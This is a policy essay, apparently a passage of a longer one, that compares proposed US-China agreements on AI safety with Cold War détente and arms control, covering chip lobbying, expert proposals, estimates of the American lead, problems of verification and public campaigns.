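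Anthropic takes the opposite side on chips. In July it called for tighter controls and said Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In September it left the Information Technology Industry Council, a major trade association, over the chip dispute (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*).

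Anthropic also wants more regulation at home. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June essay that transparency laws and chip controls "are not enough". But the company does not want American developers to fall behind while they become safer. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said in September, "You cannot do safety from second place" (Los Angeles Times). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the controls it defends on security grounds would also help its business.

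The two sides spend similar amounts on lobbying. Anthropic outspent Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). In the third quarter, Nvidia spent $2.2 million, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, each a record for the company (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, 2026). Anthropic lobbied on the export controls in the AI Overwatch Act. OpenAI's topics included safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. That protection could make it easier for rivals to coordinate on safety.

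The Trump administration has its own reason to favour exports. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, described the race as one between two "AI stacks", the chips, models and software that work together. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that on this view Washington gains when people everywhere use American technology, even if some of them are Chinese. Kissinger also expected commerce to give Washington influence, but he wanted the Soviets to have something to lose if they misbehaved, whereas the administration mainly wants American products to win.

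Companies matter much more than they did under détente, but mostly in the fight over trade. The exporters who opposed Jackson–Vanik also wanted détente to succeed, because better relations meant more sales. Nvidia could sell chips in China without any agreement on AI safety, and Anthropic wants to keep China behind in AI. A president could not count on either company to lobby Congress for an AI agreement.

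### What the experts recommend

Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council. Before Trump's May visit to Beijing, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* for a dialogue limited to safety, combined with "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls. He thinks Beijing cares more about catching up in AI than about terrorists misusing it. At the 2024 Geneva talks, he writes, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips.

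McGuire believes Beijing will negotiate seriously only if it expects to fall further behind. He says any agreement made now would be "impossible to verify", but that China would comply with a later one because superior American models could catch it cheating. His plan depends on the models being able to do this, but he does not explain how they would.

Experts disagree about how China reacts to being behind in AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind, which supports McGuire's argument. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security doubted that Beijing would want a negotiated solution while at a disadvantage. The Soviet record fits either view. Moscow accepted Reagan's zero option after he had put missiles in Europe, but only once Gorbachev was in power. McGuire himself notes that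 Chinese military strategists think arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet decline.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026), published by the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, opposes any such agreement. Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. Neoconservatives made a similar argument about democracies and dictatorships in the 1970s. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China technology without asking for its cooperation.

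Dodge and Hochberg cite an "extremely poor" Soviet record of compliance. That is too sweeping as a guide to what agreements achieve, because Moscow mostly kept within SALT II's limits for several years even though the Senate never approved the treaty. Their argument about incentives is stronger, because a country that is behind gains if its rival slows down, and gains more if it can secretly keep going.

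MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, avoid the problem of cheating by asking for much less. They want experts from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and AI help with making weapons. Neither side would give anything up in return for the other's restraint. Their example is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, in which each country affirmed a policy it already wanted. They also want senior officials at the talks alongside the experts, because the Geneva delegations were badly matched.

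In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes a similar approach, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake and tells the other what it is doing. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. American officials would not have to believe Chinese promises, but they could judge from detailed questions whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a danger. Sheehan accepts that this may not be enough.

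These modest proposals would be hard to attack at home because they give Beijing so little, but they may also be hard to get excited about. Carter's officials bored many of SALT II's natural supporters by describing it as a small step.

McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all support talks with China but want to keep chips out of them. Nixon and Kissinger made trade part of their bargain with the Soviets, but today even people who favour engagement reject that kind of linkage. They have good reason to, since Congress may soon stop negotiators from offering the best chips, and a Chinese promise made only to get chips might not last. But excluding chips leaves American negotiators with less to offer.

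### The dispute over détente in *Foreign Affairs*

In a 2024 debate in *Foreign Affairs* about the lessons of the 1970s, Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, defended détente as a mixture of engagement and containment that suited a period when the American economy was weak and the public was tired of war. The Hoover Institution's *Things Not Foreseen at Paris* makes the same case and argues that a similar mixture is needed now, because the balance of power favours Beijing more than it ever favoured Moscow. It also warns that Biden may have underestimated the role of deterrence in détente.

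Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, and Mike Gallagher, who had chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024, on the committee's website) that the United States should win its competition with China rather than manage it. In a letter to The Washington Post (2024), they called Biden's policy a "rehash" of failed détente that bred complacency. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China in Biden's White House, replied that their approach risked "runaway escalation" (Doshi, Weiss and colleagues, in *What Does America Want From China?*).

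*Pottinger and Gallagher Reply* argues that conciliation invited Soviet aggression, and that this aggression eased only after Washington became more confrontational late in Carter's term and under Reagan. It quotes Richard Pipes, the leader of Team B, who believed the Soviet regime would become less aggressive only when it was failing.

Angola and Afghanistan support their account of the 1970s. Their account of the 1980s omits that Reagan's confrontational years also brought a Soviet walkout from arms talks and a war scare, and that the rivalry eased through negotiation with Gorbachev. They also need to explain how Nixon could have confronted Moscow more strongly when Congress was trying to cut defence. Ferguson's explanation fits those political limits better, but it is harder to apply to 2026, when Congress is pushing the president to be tougher on China.

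### How far ahead is the United States?

Both sides in the Soviet debate could cite accurate figures, because some counted launchers and others counted warheads. Claims about the American lead in AI have the same problem:

| What is measured | Estimate | Given by | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | China is eight months behind | McGuire | Models that companies have not released |
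| Computing power made in 2026 | China makes about 2% as much as American firms | McGuire | Chips that China buys, rents or smuggles |
| Chip technology | China is "probably many years behind" | Bessent, in The Straits Times | What developers can achieve with weaker chips |
| Huawei's AI chip shipments in China | 572,000 in six months | Townhall | The power of each chip |

China could be years behind in making chips but only months behind in models, because its developers can use foreign chips and copy American methods. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly distinguishes a lead in computing power from a lead in models. Sheehan warns that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with limited computing power, so the United States cannot be sure of keeping its lead in safety research either.

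A lead measured in months is also hard to interpret. McGuire says AI capability doubles every four months. If that is literally true, an eight-month lead means models four times as capable, and the lead of as much as 24 months that he hopes export controls could produce means models 64 times as capable. But AI capability has no unit comparable to a warhead, so it is unclear what a model 64 times as capable could do to an opponent.

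It is less clear whether Americans are overestimating or underestimating their rival than it was in the 1970s, when American estimates overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Chinese developers publish most of their models, while American companies sometimes hold back their best, so comparing public models may understate the American lead, though Chinese companies could have unpublished models too. The relative size of the two economies is no easier to judge. Pottinger and Gallagher compare a CIA estimate that put the Soviet economy at 57 per cent of the American one with a figure of 65 per cent for China today, and think both are probably too high.

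If Americans underestimate their lead, they may reject a pause that would do them little harm. If they overestimate it, they may slow down too much or expect export controls to push Beijing to negotiate when China is about to catch up. The people making the estimates often have a stake in the answer. The Committee on the Present Danger refused money from arms manufacturers, whereas AI developers and chipmakers argue directly about a market they want to win.

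### Why AI is harder to verify than missiles

Satellites could count missile silos because the silos were large, fixed in place and slow to build. A satellite can also photograph a large data centre, but it cannot show what the chips inside are doing. A hypothetical treaty might limit each training run, the process of building a model from data, to 500,000 chip-days, the work that 10,000 chips can do in 50 days. A developer could break that limit with only 2,000 chips by running them for 300 days, for a total of 600,000 chip-days. From above, the building would look like any other data centre of its size, including one used only to answer customers' questions.

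The finished model is even harder to count. It consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with access can copy them like other computer files. Destroying a missile reduces a country's arsenal by one, but a country that deletes a model may still have other copies. Dodge and Hochberg add that the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section of their article that makes this argument.

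Inspection could solve part of the problem, as it did in the INF Treaty. The student essay in China Focus proposes outside audits of the largest training runs and counts only about two dozen leading developers in the two countries. But inspectors would need access to each developer's computers, which hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. Someone with access to a model's weights might be able to copy it, whereas American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory had no comparable way to take an SS-25.

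Counting chips looks more promising, because chips are physical objects and making them requires rare, expensive machines. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track American chips abroad. Tracking would show where a chip was but not what it was computing, and it would not cover China's own chips. Smugglers have also evaded the current controls, which is a problem for arms control and for the policy of denial that Dodge and Hochberg prefer.

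Doubts about verification therefore help opponents of an AI agreement more than they helped opponents of Soviet arms control. In 1979 supporters of SALT II could argue that it would make Soviet forces easier to monitor. Supporters of an AI treaty can't offer a similar assurance. An opponent can support an agreement in principle while demanding proof of compliance that they know nobody can yet provide. This is less of a problem for exchanges of testing methods, which can be useful even if the other side holds something back. It would be a serious problem for the rule on military decisions that Bessent described, because an outsider can hardly tell whether a person approved an attack.

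### What the public wants

Kafura reports in *What Nixon's 1972 China Trip Says About US-China Relations Today* that, before the trip, 70 per cent of Americans wanted friendlier relations with China and 76 per cent wanted an agreement to control nuclear weapons. Only 22 per cent expected the trip to produce such an agreement. In 2021, on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), Americans rated China at 33, about as low as they had rated the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Republicans gave it 23 and Democrats 39. Kafura concludes that such hostility rules out another opening like Nixon's.

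Dislike of China need not rule out an agreement on AI, because people can dislike a government and still want limits on the weapons it points at them. Republicans' ratings of the Soviet Union hit their lowest point, 22, in 1982, when most Americans favoured a nuclear freeze. Five years later, most Republicans liked the INF Treaty. The 2021 ratings of China are also several years old and measure general feelings about the country, so they are weak evidence of support for or opposition to AI talks in 2026.

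Support for an AI agreement could still fall once opponents describe the risks. Support for the nuclear freeze fell sharply when a poll asked about one that gave Moscow an advantage. Opponents could raise the same objection to an AI agreement with China, and its supporters would find it harder than freeze supporters did to promise that the other side could not cheat.

### Campaigns without a Chinese half

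Millions of Americans voted on the nuclear freeze, which called on both superpowers to halt the arms race together. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 let its signers express concern about AI, but it did not give other voters a measure to vote on.

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a clearer connection to China through ControlAI, a campaign group that has advised Senator Bernie Sanders on the bill. Connor Leahy, the group's American director, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States should seek a verifiable international system in which it and China monitor each other, so that neither builds machines that keep improving themselves. The freeze campaign wanted something close to this. But an act of Congress can bind only people and companies under American law, so a mutual limit would also need a Chinese counterpart.

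Opposition to data centres is the most local of these efforts, as the freeze campaign was when it began in the towns of western Massachusetts, but its aims are different. One of the main complaints is the cost of electricity, and Congress is considering the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make developers pay for the power their data centres use. Residents can get lower bills, or keep a data centre out of their town, without China doing anything.

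Trump has tried to turn the issue against them. In September he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about, and he accused Beijing of encouraging it. Reagan made a similar charge against the freeze movement, and the FBI's findings only partly supported him. Trump's charge needs the same kind of investigation. Even if it is false, it could make opponents of data centres reluctant to speak in favour of talks with Beijing.

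None of the three campaigns appears to have organised voters behind talks with China. The freeze movement put pressure on Reagan because members of Congress knew how their own towns and states had voted. Senators who want an AI agreement have no such results to show Trump. Opponents of data centres are much like the peace groups that asked only their own country to stop, until Randall Forsberg persuaded them to demand the same of Moscow.
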